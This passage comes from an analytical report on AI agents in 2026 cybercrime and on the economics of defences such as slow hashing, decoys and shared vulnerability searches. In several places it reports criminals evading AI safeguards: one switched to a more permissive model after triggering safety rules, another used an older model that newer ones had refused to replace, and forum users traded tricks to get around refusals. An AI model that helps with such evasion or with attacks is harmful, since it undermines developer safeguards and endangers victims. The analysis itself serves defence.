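| Total | 2,122 | 2,830 |

The ten largest groups listed fewer victims than they had six months earlier. All the growth came from small and new gangs, whose combined victim count more than doubled. Davison reports that 117 gangs claimed victims in the third quarter, up from 91 in the second, and 42 of them did so for the first time. The number of gangs therefore rose 29%, while Comparitech's count of victims rose 27% over the same months, so the average gang was probably no more productive than before.

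The new gangs may have formed because agents let people start on their own who couldn't have done so before. Or experienced criminals may have left large gangs and carried on under new names, in which case the same people did the same work. The history of The Gentlemen fits the second explanation. A Nord researcher told Palmer that its founder seems to have run one of Qilin's best crews of affiliates. After a dispute over money, the founder set up a rival gang and lured former colleagues by offering them 90% of each ransom, when the usual share is 70% to 80%.

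That offer also suggests that skilled people were still scarce in ransomware in 2026 and that agents hadn't yet replaced them. If agents could already do affiliates' work, a new gang would have no reason to outbid its competitors for affiliates. This evidence covers only one gang and comes from posts on an underground forum. But analysts can track the affiliates' share, which should fall if agents take over the break-ins.

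THE Journal's *Check Point Researchers* (2026) describes how the Gentlemen built a management tool in three days with AI's help. The AI saved them work they had to do only once, but one member warned the others that "you still need to understand what you are doing."

### How small the victims are

Small organizations made up 96% of ransomware victims in Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, according to Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report*. eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* misstates this as ransomware "impacting 96% of small and midsize businesses," a different claim that can't be right. In the British government's survey, 1% of businesses reported ransomware.

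Even the correct figure, that small firms make up 96% of victims, is a poor measure of how broadly attackers choose targets, because nearly all businesses are small. If 99.5% of firms count as small, the other 0.5% account for 4% of victims, eight times their share of all firms. The figure would also barely change if attackers turned to smaller firms. If attacks on small firms doubled and attacks on large ones stayed level, the small firms' share would rise from 96% to 98%, which looks like noise. A better measure is the number of victims per 10,000 firms in each size band, tracked over several years.

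Nord's figures have a similar problem. Firms with up to 200 employees and $25 million in revenue were already the most frequent victims in 2025, so they could not move up the ranking. Food Logistics reports that they were also the most frequent victims in the first half of 2026.

Other evidence on victim size is indirect. *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (Poddar, 2026) reports Chainalysis's finding that the price of access to a victim's network on criminal markets fell from $1,427 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. Cheaper access makes smaller firms worth attacking, but the average price could also have fallen because sellers were offering access to smaller firms. Most of the fall also came before agents were breaking into companies in bulk. Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) contrasts gangs that pick large companies, at much greater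 expense per target, with Akira, which attacks as many victims as it can, whatever their size. Akira's approach gave it a steady advantage in market share before agents arrived, so a shift toward small firms could continue for reasons that predate agents.

Small firms do seem easier to attack. In a survey by the security company Sophos, 34% of firms with 100 to 250 employees stopped an attack before the criminals locked their data or demanded money, compared with 46% of firms with 3,001 to 5,000. The survey includes no firm with fewer than 100 employees, so it misses the corner shops and dental practices that made up most of the new targets in the power-law calculation.

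### How intruders got in

Agents are good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so if they were behind more of the attacks, break-ins through flaws should have become more common. Verizon's figures, which draw on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, seem to support this. Attackers got in through flaws in 31% of breaches and with stolen passwords in 13%, the first time in the study's 19 years that passwords were not the most common way in.

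However, Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) dates the data to November 2024 through October 2025, before any of the agent campaigns against shops and payment companies. Verizon's researchers mostly blame slow repairs, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. The typical organization took almost two weeks longer to fix a known flaw than it had the year before.

Sophos's survey, *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), points in the opposite direction from Verizon's study. It found that exploited flaws caused 18% of ransomware attacks, down 14 percentage points from a year earlier, while malicious email and phishing together caused half. Verizon covers breaches of every kind, while Sophos asks firms what they believe caused one kind of attack, so an analyst shouldn't pick one study because it supports the theory.

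Neither percentage measures attack volume. If agents doubled both the number of break-ins through flaws and the number through phishing, the shares would stay the same.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list of flaws that attackers have exploited, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch*, which supplied some of Verizon's data, describes a significant increase in the number of flaws from this list that organizations had to repair. A flaw that criminals used against one company counts the same on the list as one they used against 10,000. The list also omits mistakes in the code of a company's own website, because CISA lists only flaws with an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. If an AI agent broke into 100 companies through 100 different mistakes of this kind, the list would not change.

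The list could still test whether agents make rarely used software worth attacking, as Carlini and colleagues argued. If they do, the products on the list should become less popular on average. The test would be somewhat biased because CISA keeps the list mainly for federal agencies and focuses on the software they use.

### Counting claims per policy

Insurers hold better data on small firms than anyone else, because they know both how many customers they have and how many were attacked. Dividing claims by policies gives a rate that doesn't depend on what gangs publish.

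Even a large rise in attacks can be hard to detect in a small sample. Suppose a survey asks 2,000 firms about ransomware, and 1% report it. If the true rate rose by half, to 1.5%, the expected number of firms reporting it would rise from 20 to 30, and chance alone often produces a difference that large. For an insurer with 50,000 small customers, the same increase would raise claims from 500 to 750, which chance could not plausibly explain.

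Insurance claims also miss some attacks. The smallest firms often have no cyber insurance, and those that do may not claim for a loss below the deductible. Insurers can change the claim rate by refusing firms with weak security. To test the labor explanation, an insurer should compare firms of the same size that met the same security requirements in both years, and count any failed attempts that customers report.

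### Inside the criminals' consoles

The best evidence that some criminals have handed attacks over to agents comes from the criminals' own systems. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) examines ARTEX, an open-source program that directs a group of AI agents to test a network's security. Check Point found 2,557 systems that were running ARTEX or had run it, of which 1,608 were live and open to the internet. Ten had exposed their entire databases by mistake, so the researchers could read the operators' instructions and see what the agents did.

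Most operators set a goal and then only checked on progress or changed priorities. In one campaign against cryptocurrency services, the agents worked through 292 objectives and exchanged 400,791 messages, about 1,370 per objective, without further instruction from the operator. *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026) states that the agents reported 230 findings but earned the attacker nothing. They sometimes mistook a successful server reply for proof that they had stolen money.

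On November 13 the FBI warned that criminals around the world were using ARTEX (Eswar, 2026, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Weaponizing ARTEX AI Framework to Launch Autonomous Cyberattacks*). The warning is a separate reason to think the problem goes beyond ten careless operators.

None of this shows how many criminals use agents. ARTEX's developer made it for testing systems with permission, and security teams also run it, so the 1,608 live systems include an unknown number of lawful ones. The ten databases came from about 0.6% of the live systems, run by people who had set the program up badly. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) calls the 292 objectives "targets," but an objective is a task, and several may concern the same company.

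Check Point sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to publicize the danger, but it also reported that the campaign earned $0. Check Point Research's earlier *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) described criminals' adoption of AI as widespread but uneven. Research that Check Point published in July found some use of AI at every stage of an attack, but an executive told reporters that this did not yet amount to fully autonomous hacking, according to Defense One (2026).

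### What criminals tell each other

The evidence for shallow adoption comes from what ordinary cybercriminals write to one another. Hughes and two colleagues at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre searched its collection of forum posts for mentions of AI between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and December 2025. They found 97,895 threads, read 3,203 closely and used software to sort the rest by topic. None of the AI topics they tracked ever had more than 100 new threads in a month.

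Hughes and colleagues found few mentions of agents on these forums and nobody selling AI services for setting up servers, running botnets or cashing out. They would have expected such a market if the tools worked, because criminals there normally sell or share whatever makes money. Tricks for getting around the safety rules of commercial models rarely worked for more than a week, which made large-scale use harder. Beginners got little from AI coding tools because they couldn't find the mistakes in the code, and ready-made scripts were easier to use.

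The researchers then extended the data to 10 July 2026, with a later sample of 175,290 threads. If this later sample covers the same forums in the same way, threads that mention AI appeared about four times as often after December 2025 as before. From January 2026, many forum members adopted Anthropic's Claude for ordinary programming, and some discussed agents, mostly for dull administrative work. Many announced finishing a project with AI's help and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

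Other observers describe much more interest. TechRadar's *'In 2026, cybercrime has reached a point of total convergence'* reports a 1,500% increase in criminal discussion of AI, as measured by the security company Flashpoint. That is 16 times as much discussion, but it could mean a rise from only five threads a month to 80. The amount of discussion is also a poor measure of attacks, because beginners who like the idea of hacking post about it, while crews with working agents may not.

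The forum study and the ARTEX study cover different people and periods, and the forum data end in the month when the campaign against online retailers began. But both found people who could produce more code or more break-ins with AI and then earned nothing from them. For now, the evidence fits the view that agents have cut the labor of breaking in faster than the labor of making money afterward.

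Cheap open-weight models may have weakened one of the barriers the forum study found. After the JadePuffer attack, an analyst at Expel told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models require expertise and computing power. A few months later, Chinese models were the most common in the ten ARTEX databases. One operator switched to a more permissive Chinese model when their requests triggered the safety rules of Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

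### The Binance theft

The largest theft of 2026 took a great deal of human work. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). A November report in Futurism on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, with sham job interviews and the hijacking of a Binance AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

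The profit condition explains why attackers would still spend months on a target like this. Twenty people working for six months at $25 an hour would put in 19,200 hours and cost $480,000. If only one such attempt in 100 succeeded and the thieves kept a tenth of the money, an attempt would still bring in $6.3 million on average, 13 times the cost of the labor. Agents that did all the work for free would raise the average profit from $5.8 million to $6.3 million, about 8%. At a firm that would yield $400 on average and takes $500 of labor to attack, the same agents would turn an average loss of $100 into a profit of $400.

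The theft fits the prediction that people will keep working on the most valuable targets while agents extend attacks to less valuable ones. This is weak evidence, because people would also have done this work if agents couldn't do it yet. The number of skilled people may also limit how many exchanges North Korea can prepare to rob at once. If so, using agents for part of the preparation could lead to more thefts of this size, even though each one was already well worth its cost.

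The theft also shows that the number of attacks can be a poor measure of the damage. It counts as one incident, but it was worth almost half of the $14 billion that scams are known to have received in cryptocurrency in 2025.

### Which pattern would settle it

Unless criminals are already using agents widely, flat attack figures don't refute the idea that human hours were the limit. An analyst should therefore find out how widely criminals use agents before interpreting the totals.

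One way to check the estimate is to look at when attackers work. The email hijackers in Google's study kept office hours, but agents run all the time. As agents take over, the early scouting of networks should spread evenly over the week, with about 29% of it at weekends. The weekend share depends less on how many attacks defenders detect than a total count does. It works best for scouting, because gangs already prefer to lock a firm's computers at night or during holidays, when few staff are watching.

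Once agents are common, other records can separate a shortage of hours from a shortage of ways to cash out:

| Record | If hours were the limit | If cashing out is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Paying victims per crew | Rise | Stay level |
| Claims per policy | Rise faster for small firms than for large ones | Rise no faster for small firms |
| Launderers' fees | Stay level at first | Rise as crews compete for launderers |

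A rise in all the records at once would be less informative, because better detection or weaker policing could also cause it. It helps to compare card theft from online shops, which agents have proved able to carry out, with bank account theft, which still requires money mules to empty the accounts. If card theft grows several-fold while account theft grows at its old pace, better detection is an unlikely cause unless it improved for only one of them. If agents become common among card thieves and neither crime grows, human hours were probably not what limited card theft. The comparison would mislead if criminals moved from one crime to the other, so an analyst should also check that account theft didn't fall by as much as card theft rose.

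## Raising the cost of attacking each target

If agents have made it cheap to attack one more target, defenders can try to make it expensive again. Attacking an average target is profitable when d × V > C, where d is the density of viable targets, V is the revenue from a successful attack (the gain G plus the cost of the attempt) and C is the marginal cost per target. Defenders can raise C, lower d or lower G.

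Suppose one firm in 250 is viable, roughly the density the 2026 campaigns suggested, and a viable firm brings in $10,000. The average firm is then worth $40 to an attacker. When an attack took 20 hours of labor at $25 an hour, it cost $500, so attacking firms at random lost an average of $460 per firm. An agent that does the work for $25 leaves an average profit of $15 per firm, and one that does it for $3 leaves $37. To make random attacks unprofitable, defenders have to eliminate that profit for less than the attacks would have cost them.

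| Method | What it changes | Price to the defender | Attacker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for each attempt | Raises C | Honest users pay too | Use stolen computers or cheap labor |
| Slow password hashing | Raises C for each guess | Slower logins, busier servers | Custom chips, better-informed guesses |
| Decoys | Lower d and waste effort | Building and running them | Learn to recognize them |
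| Unusual or randomized systems | Lower d | Looking after software few others use | Agents that adapt to each system |
| Finding one's own flaws first | Lowers d, raises C | Model fees and staff time for repairs | Search with a better model |

### Charges per attempt

Email was the first test of this idea. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, presented in 1992, Dwork and Naor (1993) proposed that a sender's computer should solve a small puzzle before a mailbox accepts the message. The puzzle has to take moderate work to solve and almost none to check. Solving a thousand puzzles also has to take about a thousand times as much work as solving one, so that bulk senders can't reduce the work per message. One candidate is finding a square root in arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, which takes about a thousand multiplications to solve and one to check.

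The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a sender can't reuse an answer. If each puzzle takes ten seconds, someone writing to a friend would hardly notice, but a million messages would keep one computer busy for 116 days. Approved bulk senders could pay a fee for a shortcut, and recipients could exempt people who write to them regularly.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. A computer for sending spam cost under $1 a day to run, and a spammer with 100 of them might want another $1 a day from each as a wage. At 0.1 cents per email, a price spammers had charged in the past, each computer could earn that $2 by sending 2,000 emails. The puzzle therefore had to take 43 seconds, which would limit each computer to 2,000 emails a day. The average computer sent about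 60 legitimate emails a day, so the limit was about 33 times what an ordinary user needed.

But spammers would buy fast computers. *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* describes puzzles that narrow this advantage because their solving time depends on memory speed, which varies less between computers than processor speed. Even these puzzles took four times as long on a slow television set-top box as on a fast workstation, which cuts the margin from 33 to about eight.

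Spammers could also use other people's computers. If they controlled a million hijacked machines, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would require a limit of 250 emails per machine per day, only four times what the average user sends. Laurie and Clayton checked these limits against a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Spammers' machines run all day, while many people switch on a computer just to send mail, so the fairest comparison is by the hour. Compared that way, the limits would have inconvenienced between 5% and 13% of legitimate users. According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines had made the scheme unusable. Camp and Liu proposed combining the puzzles with a record of each sender's behavior. More than 95% of computers sending email for the first time are sending spam, so new senders could be given most of the puzzle work.

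Solving a CAPTCHA takes human time, which criminals can buy for about a tenth of a cent per puzzle. Even at that price, requiring one CAPTCHA per email would be enough to stop spam. It would have added about $350,000 to the cost of the Storm campaign, which brought in $2,732 in orders. But honest people would also have to solve a puzzle for every email they sent.

The same charge does almost nothing to deter an agent, because a tenth of a cent adds only 0.03% to the cost of a $3 attack. Removing the $37 profit would take a charge of $37 per attack, or 0.37 cents per page if the agent requests 10,000 pages. On a computer that costs $1 a day to run, that is more than five minutes of computing per page, which no customer would wait for. An attacker using hijacked machines would pay nothing for that computing.

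### Slow password hashing

Making each attempt take more computation works much better for stored passwords. A careful website stores only a *hash* of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to calculate from the password and practically impossible to reverse. A thief who steals the hashes can guess a password, hash the guess and see whether the result matches. The website can't lock the thief out after a few wrong guesses, because the guessing happens on the thief's own machines. But it can choose a slow hash function, which slows down every guess.

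Blocki, Harsha and Zhou, in *On the Economics of Offline Password Cracking*, modeled a thief who stops when the next guess costs more than it is likely to return. Let *v* be the value of a cracked password, *k* the cost of one guess, *p* the share of users who chose the next password on the thief's list, and λ the share whose passwords came earlier on the list. The thief keeps going as long as

v × p > k × (1 − λ).

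If all the earlier guesses were wrong, the chance that the next one is right is p / (1 − λ). So this is the profit condition applied to a single guess.

In data on 70 million Yahoo users, the share of passwords found after *t* guesses closely follows λ = 0.0211 × t^0.2166. By this formula, ten guesses find 3.5% of the passwords, a thousand find 9%, a million find 42%, and about 54 million find them all. The table applies the model to these users, assuming each password is worth $4, the low end of an older range of black-market prices. Yahoo passwords later sold for around $1. A quadrillion basic hashes cost an estimated $7.

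| Hashing method | Delay at login | Cost of a million guesses | Guesses per account before the thief stops | Passwords cracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBKDF2 with 100,000 rounds, as LastPass used | 0.01 seconds | $0.0007 | Never stops | 100% |
| PBKDF2 with 10 million rounds | 1 second | $0.07 | Never stops | 100% |
| Memory-hard function with 10 million rounds | 1 second | $233 | About 290 | About 7% |

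PBKDF2, a common password-hashing function, repeats a simple hash many times. Thieves can build chips that compute the hash far more cheaply than a website's server can. A *memory-hard* function also ties up a lot of memory, which costs about the same for everyone. With such a function, doubling the delay roughly quadruples the thief's cost, because each guess needs twice as much memory for twice as long.

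So with a memory-hard function, anyone whose password isn't among the 300 or so most common is safe from this thief, even though the password is no stronger. Computing gets cheaper, though, and the 7% would rise to about 28% if a guess cost a hundredth as much. The 7% is also based on the assumption that rare passwords follow the same curve as common ones. Without that assumption, Blocki and colleagues calculated that memory-hard functions could limit the share of cracked passwords to about 22% with a delay of under a second.

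The method works because a user needs one hash per login, while a thief needs hundreds or millions per account. With email, by contrast, the limit that would stop a spammer was only four to eight times what an ordinary user needed. The method makes logins slower, and the server must be able to handle the extra work at busy times. Some researchers have proposed building a CAPTCHA into the hash, so that a thief needs a person's help with each guess. At a tenth of a cent per puzzle, a million guesses would cost $1,000, about four times as much as with the memory-hard function, but every user would have to solve a puzzle at every login.

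The thief in the model knows which passwords are popular but nothing about each user. An agent could read someone's public posts and guess their dog's name first. Five cents of research pays for itself if it raises the chance of cracking a password worth $4 by 1.25 percentage points. Slow hashing makes each guess cost more, but it does little to protect a password that is among the first guesses.

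### How many decoys would remove the profit

Phantom targets reduce the share of viable targets among those an attacker sees. Herley suggested creating fake online bank accounts to waste the time of people guessing passwords, and pointed out that scam emails become less profitable when people who don't intend to pay reply to them.

Suppose defenders add *x* decoys for every real firm, and the attacker wastes *w* dollars on each. The profit disappears when

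x = (d × V − C) / w.

If the attacker can't tell a decoy from a real firm, *w* is the full cost of an attack. At $25 per target, x = 15 / 25 = 0.6, so six decoys for every ten real firms are enough. At $3 per target, x = 37 / 3 = 12.3. When the cost of an attack falls about eightfold, defenders need about 20 times as many decoys.

The number of decoys needed also depends on the share of firms that are viable targets. If one firm in 100 is viable, defenders need three decoys per firm when an attack costs $25 and 32 when it costs $3. If one in 1,000 is viable, attacking firms at random loses money at $25 even without decoys, but at $3 defenders need 2.3 decoys per firm. Attackers who rank their targets start with the most promising, so decoys work best if they look like those targets.

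Suppose a decoy costs $50 a year to run and victims lose five times what attackers take, the ratio in Murray and colleagues' ransomware estimates. An attack then costs the average firm about $200. If attackers spend $25 per target, enough decoys to make attacks unprofitable cost $30 a year per firm, which is worth paying if the average firm would otherwise face at least one attack every six years. If attackers spend $3 per target, the decoys cost about $617 a year per firm, which is worth paying only if the average firm would otherwise face more than three attacks a year.

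Attackers can respond by telling their agents how to recognize decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that an AI agent correctly identified open-source decoys in 97% of cases when its instructions listed what to look for, and in 19% without the list. The agent comes from *Rouxii* (2026), whose experiments show that the effect of decoys changes sharply once an attacker knows their typical features. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a way to check for decoys (which security researchers call honeypots) and leave when it became suspicious. The checks cut the money wasted on each decoy it entered by more than 90%, but the test network was designed so that the final check could tell decoys from real systems.

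| The attacker | Decoys per real firm at $25 | Decoys per real firm at $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Can't recognize decoys | 0.6 | 12 |
| Leaves a decoy after spending a tenth of the usual cost | 6 | 123 |
| Recognizes 97% of decoys at no cost | 20 | 411 |

Nobody will run 411 decoys for every real firm, so cheap, standard decoys can hold off only attackers who don't check for them. To stop the others, a decoy has to be hard to recognize or waste more of the attacker's money.

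### Decoys that respond to the agent

Recent experiments have tried to do both. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a decoy that grows as an agent explores it. The protected website advertises a fake maintenance login, which leads to a simulated server. When the agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small AI model writes one that fits what the agent is looking for. A separate program saves the file so that it stays the same if the agent comes back.

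The researchers set four AI models to attack 15 web applications with known flaws. Each model had three tries at each application, with up to 200 actions per try. With no defense, attacks succeeded in 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application. With 13 fixed traps based on research from 2024 and 2025, the number was still 29. The agents ignored six of the traps as unrelated to what they were investigating, and gave up on five others after one or two checks. A conventional fake server reduced the successes to 19, and AgentSnare reduced them to zero.

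Zero in 60 could still happen by chance if the true rate were as high as 5%, but that is about a tenth of the rate without a defense. AgentSnare also used up half of the agents' actions, which roughly doubles the cost of a given amount of work on the real target. In 648 of the 724 cases where agents reported success, their evidence came from the decoy. Checking for false reports could bring back some of the human labor that agents removed. If nine in ten reports are false and each report takes two hours to check at $11 an hour, a criminal spends $220 on checking for every real break-in.

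The researchers also tested AgentSnare against the agent from *Rouxii*, which looks for signs of a decoy. The agent exploited three of the 15 applications when they had no defense and none when AgentSnare protected them. AgentSnare's decoy is different each time, so it has no standard features to look for. The agent did become more careful about claiming success, and 78% of its claims rested on decoy evidence, compared with 97% for an unwarned agent using the same model.

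*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested a similar idea, with much weaker results. Its decoy was a fake page beside a real one with a serious flaw, meant to trick the agent into handing over the key to the attacker's own AI account. Eight agents, each run with two models, succeeded in 46 of 48 attacks without the defense and 38 with it. Two of the agents fell from 11 successes in 12 attacks to five, but the other six together fell only from 35 in 36 to 33. One of those six was Strix, the tool that criminals used against online shops and payment companies, which fell from six successes in six attacks to five. Fixed decoys prevented only two of the 46 successful attacks, though they raised the agents' token use and time.

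The two decoys probably performed differently because the AgentTrap test was easier for the attackers. An agent can fall for a fake page and still exploit an obvious flaw on the real one. In the AgentSnare test, the agents succeeded less than half the time even without a defense, and they had a fixed number of actions, which the decoy could use up. A criminal could allow more actions, so AgentSnare may not keep a patient attacker's success rate at zero.

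In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), the website sends anyone it identifies as an attacker to an isolated copy of itself, so even a successful attack damages only the copy. This design doesn't have to compete for the agent's attention, but it must identify the attacker before the attack succeeds.

### What a decoy costs its owner

A decoy that uses a commercial AI model can cost its owner as much as the attack costs the criminal. Wang and colleagues estimate that keeping one agent busy with their decoy, AgentSnare, would cost $0.31 to $3.61 in fees, depending on the model. The criminal may spend only $3 on the whole attack. The researchers avoided the fees by training a small model that runs on a single graphics card and can handle 32 attackers at once.

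In *Make the Adversary Spend More*, Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026) propose judging decoys by the effort an attacker wastes divided by what the defender spends. The defender's side includes staff time, electricity and the risk to its own systems. They cut the cost of running an AI-based decoy by about 63%, mostly by letting ordinary software answer whatever it could, but they have not yet measured how much effort attackers waste. They expect decoys to work best against attackers who place a low value on each target. A state that badly wants one firm's designs will accept the wasted effort, so decoys can only delay it and reveal its methods.

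Decoys that contain worthless data can also lower an attacker's gain. If half of the card numbers in a stolen file are fake and a buyer can't tell which, the file is worth about half as much.

This evidence doesn't show that decoys are the best use of a defender's money. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies compare a system with decoys to an equally secure system without them. In the AgentSnare test, fixing the 15 known flaws would also have stopped those attacks.

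### Diversity when agents adapt

Unusual systems used to protect their owners because a criminal had to prepare separately for each kind. An agent that examines each firm before choosing its approach removes much of that protection, as in the earlier example of 20 kinds of weakness. Xie and colleagues likewise contrast an attack script that follows fixed steps with an agent that revises its plan after each result.

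Diversity still raises the attacker's costs, because the agent has to figure out how each unfamiliar system works. If that adds $5 to a $25 attack, C rises by 20%. But in the earlier calculation for a million firms, a small rise in C protected far fewer firms than a fall in d.

Randomness should hold up better against AI agents than unusual software does. Modern operating systems use address space layout randomization, which places a program's parts at random positions in memory each time it runs. Herley gives it as an example of a defense that turns a scalable attack into a non-scalable one, because a method that works on one machine fails on the next. An agent can understand unfamiliar code, but it can't deduce a random address. It has to guess the address or find a second flaw that reveals it. Randomization also takes defenders very little effort, whereas a firm with unusual software has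 to maintain it with little outside help.

### Spending more tokens than the attacker

Defenders can use the same agents to find and fix their own flaws before an attacker arrives. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) argues that to secure a system, its owner must then spend more tokens looking for weaknesses than attackers will spend exploiting them. AISI allowed Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated company network, which Breunig prices at $12,500, or $125,000 for all ten attempts. None of the models AISI tested at that budget showed diminishing returns. The money a defender needs to spend depends on what a break-in is worth to criminals, so it doesn't fall when tokens get cheaper.

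Breunig compares this to proof of work, the system by which cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin reward whoever does the most computing. Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who blogs as antirez, replied that the comparison is wrong. Enough computing will always solve a cryptocurrency puzzle, but a model that searches the same code repeatedly eventually runs out of new ideas and is then limited by its ability. Sanfilippo's example is the old flaw in OpenBSD, which exists only because three weaknesses combine. Weak models report one or two of them, often by guesswork, without seeing how they fit together. Sanfilippo argues that no number of tokens would make such a model understand the flaw, so better models and earlier access to them will decide who wins.

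Both arguments fit the evidence, because they concern different tasks. AISI's simulation is a long chain of steps, and more tokens help an agent that can already do each one. Finding the OpenBSD flaw required one difficult insight. Crosley reports in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that by July 2026 four publicly available closed models had completed the simulation, the best in up to seven of ten attempts. An open-weight model, Kimi K3, completed it in one of ten. Prices also suggest that the number of tokens is a poor measure of either side's strength. Breunig's figures work out at $125 per million tokens, while the criminal who attacked payment companies paid just over one cent per million.

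### One flaw is enough for the attacker

A simple calculation shows when outspending the attacker matters. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and each run of an AI model has a 1% chance of finding each flaw. The defender makes *R* runs and fixes every flaw found. The attacker then makes *A* runs and needs to find only one flaw that the defender missed. The chance that the defender misses a given flaw and the attacker finds it is 0.99^R × (1 − 0.99^A).

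| Defender's runs | Attacker's runs | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 93% |
| 200 | 200 | 71% |
| 500 | 500 | 6% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 6% |

When both sides make 100 runs, the attacker nearly always wins, because the defender misses more than a third of the flaws. The defender nearly always wins at 500 runs each, and doubling the attacker's runs barely changes the result. So a defender who has searched thoroughly doesn't need to match the attacker's spending. At $20 a run, the defender's 500 runs cost $10,000, plus the cost of repairs. Breaking into the system before that search would have taken an attacker about ten runs, or $210. After the repairs, attackers who give up after 100 runs spend about $49,000 per success.

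Sanfilippo's point changes the result. Suppose the system also has one subtle flaw that the defender's model finds in only one run in 10,000. After 500 runs, there is a 95% chance that the defender still hasn't found it. If a new model then finds it in 1% of runs, an attacker who makes 100 runs has about a 60% chance of getting in through that flaw alone. Defenders therefore have to search again each time a better model comes out. Blank (2026) similarly argues in *Anthropic Mythos* that one-time improvements won't be enough and that defenders will have to keep investing as attacks improve.

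### When one fix protects many

A small shop may have little reason to spend $10,000 searching its software for flaws. If it has a 5% chance each year of an attack that costs it $50,000, its expected loss is $2,500 a year. But if 10,000 shops use the same software and split the cost of the search, each pays $1. Breunig makes this argument for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use. Companies that rely on the same package can all spend tokens on securing it, and together they will probably spend more than any one of them could afford. Attackers will also spend more on a widely used package, because a flaw in it gives them access to more targets. But their extra spending gains them little once the defenders have searched thoroughly.

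Some programmers now prefer the opposite approach. Breunig quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, who would rather have a model write a simple function than depend on someone else's package. This gives a firm unusual code, which used to offer some protection because an attacker had to spend hours reading it. If an agent can find a flaw for $210 in code that no one has searched for flaws, as in the example, that protection adds $210 to the cost of an attack.

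A fix to shared software protects a firm only against flaws in that software. Patching a program that a million shops use, for example, does not correct a mistake that one shop made in its own website.

Each firm also has to install the repair. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 shops do so within a week. If attackers can't tell which shops are left, the share of shops that are vulnerable falls to a tenth of what it was, and at $3 per target the average shop may no longer be worth attacking. But many programs reveal their version number to anyone who connects, so an agent can pick out the 1,000 shops that haven't installed the repair. Attackers can also learn from the repair where the flaw was, so those shops are in more danger than before anyone fixed it.

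## Controls that many defenders share, and who pays for them

A small business can't search all its software for flaws or surround itself with decoys. But attackers depend on a few kinds of company, such as AI developers, card networks, cryptocurrency exchanges and hosting firms. A decision by one of these companies can make attacks harder for thousands of attackers at once. But it reduces the number of attacks only if it tightens whatever currently limits them, which may be the attackers' hours, their budget for tokens, their capacity to cash out or the number of targets worth attacking.

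The crew of ten in the earlier example could afford 2,000 attacks a month at $25 each but could cash out the proceeds of only 625. If AI developers doubled the cost of an attack, the crew could still afford 1,000 and would still make 625. The token budget would limit the crew only if an attack cost more than $80. If banks and exchanges halved the number of breaches the crew could cash out, the crew would immediately drop to about 310 attacks a month.

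| Control | Limit it tightens | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and account bans by AI developers | Tokens, and some labor | Developers, and defenders whose requests they wrongly refuse |
| Cutting criminal sellers off from card payments | Cash-out | Brand owners and banks |
| Bans on ransom payments | Targets | Victims who would have paid |
| Exchange controls | Cash-out | Exchanges and their honest customers |
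| Takedowns of servers and services | Labor | Police and hosting companies |
| Liability, insurance terms, safer defaults, public money | Targets | Software makers, firms, taxpayers |

### Refusals, bans and identity checks

Sela found that the criminal who attacked online retailers in 2026 directed the campaign through Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, because newer ones had refused the requests. Only the program in which the criminal typed instructions used Claude. The programs that scanned the shops and broke into them used open-weight GLM and DeepSeek models.

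Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides the best evidence that refusals work. All the hacking cases it describes, from December 2025 to August 2026, involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no such activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards. But Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, and criminals had less than three months to try Fable 5, which came out in June.

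Refusals push criminals toward models that are cheaper but less capable. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt on a simulated company network with a budget of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far on that network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Refusals should therefore protect well-run corporate networks more than shops with one weak website. They also take up some of criminals' time, because the tricks that Hughes and colleagues saw for getting around them soon stopped working.

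Account bans and identity checks work only if the person using an account is the person who opened it. Anthropic reports that extortionists, whom it suspects of belonging to a group called ShinyHunters, stole AI access keys while breaking into companies and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. An identity check on the key's owner would have found an honest customer, who would also have been billed for any charges. A spending cap on each key, or a rule that it works only from the customer's own computers, would do more to stop this.

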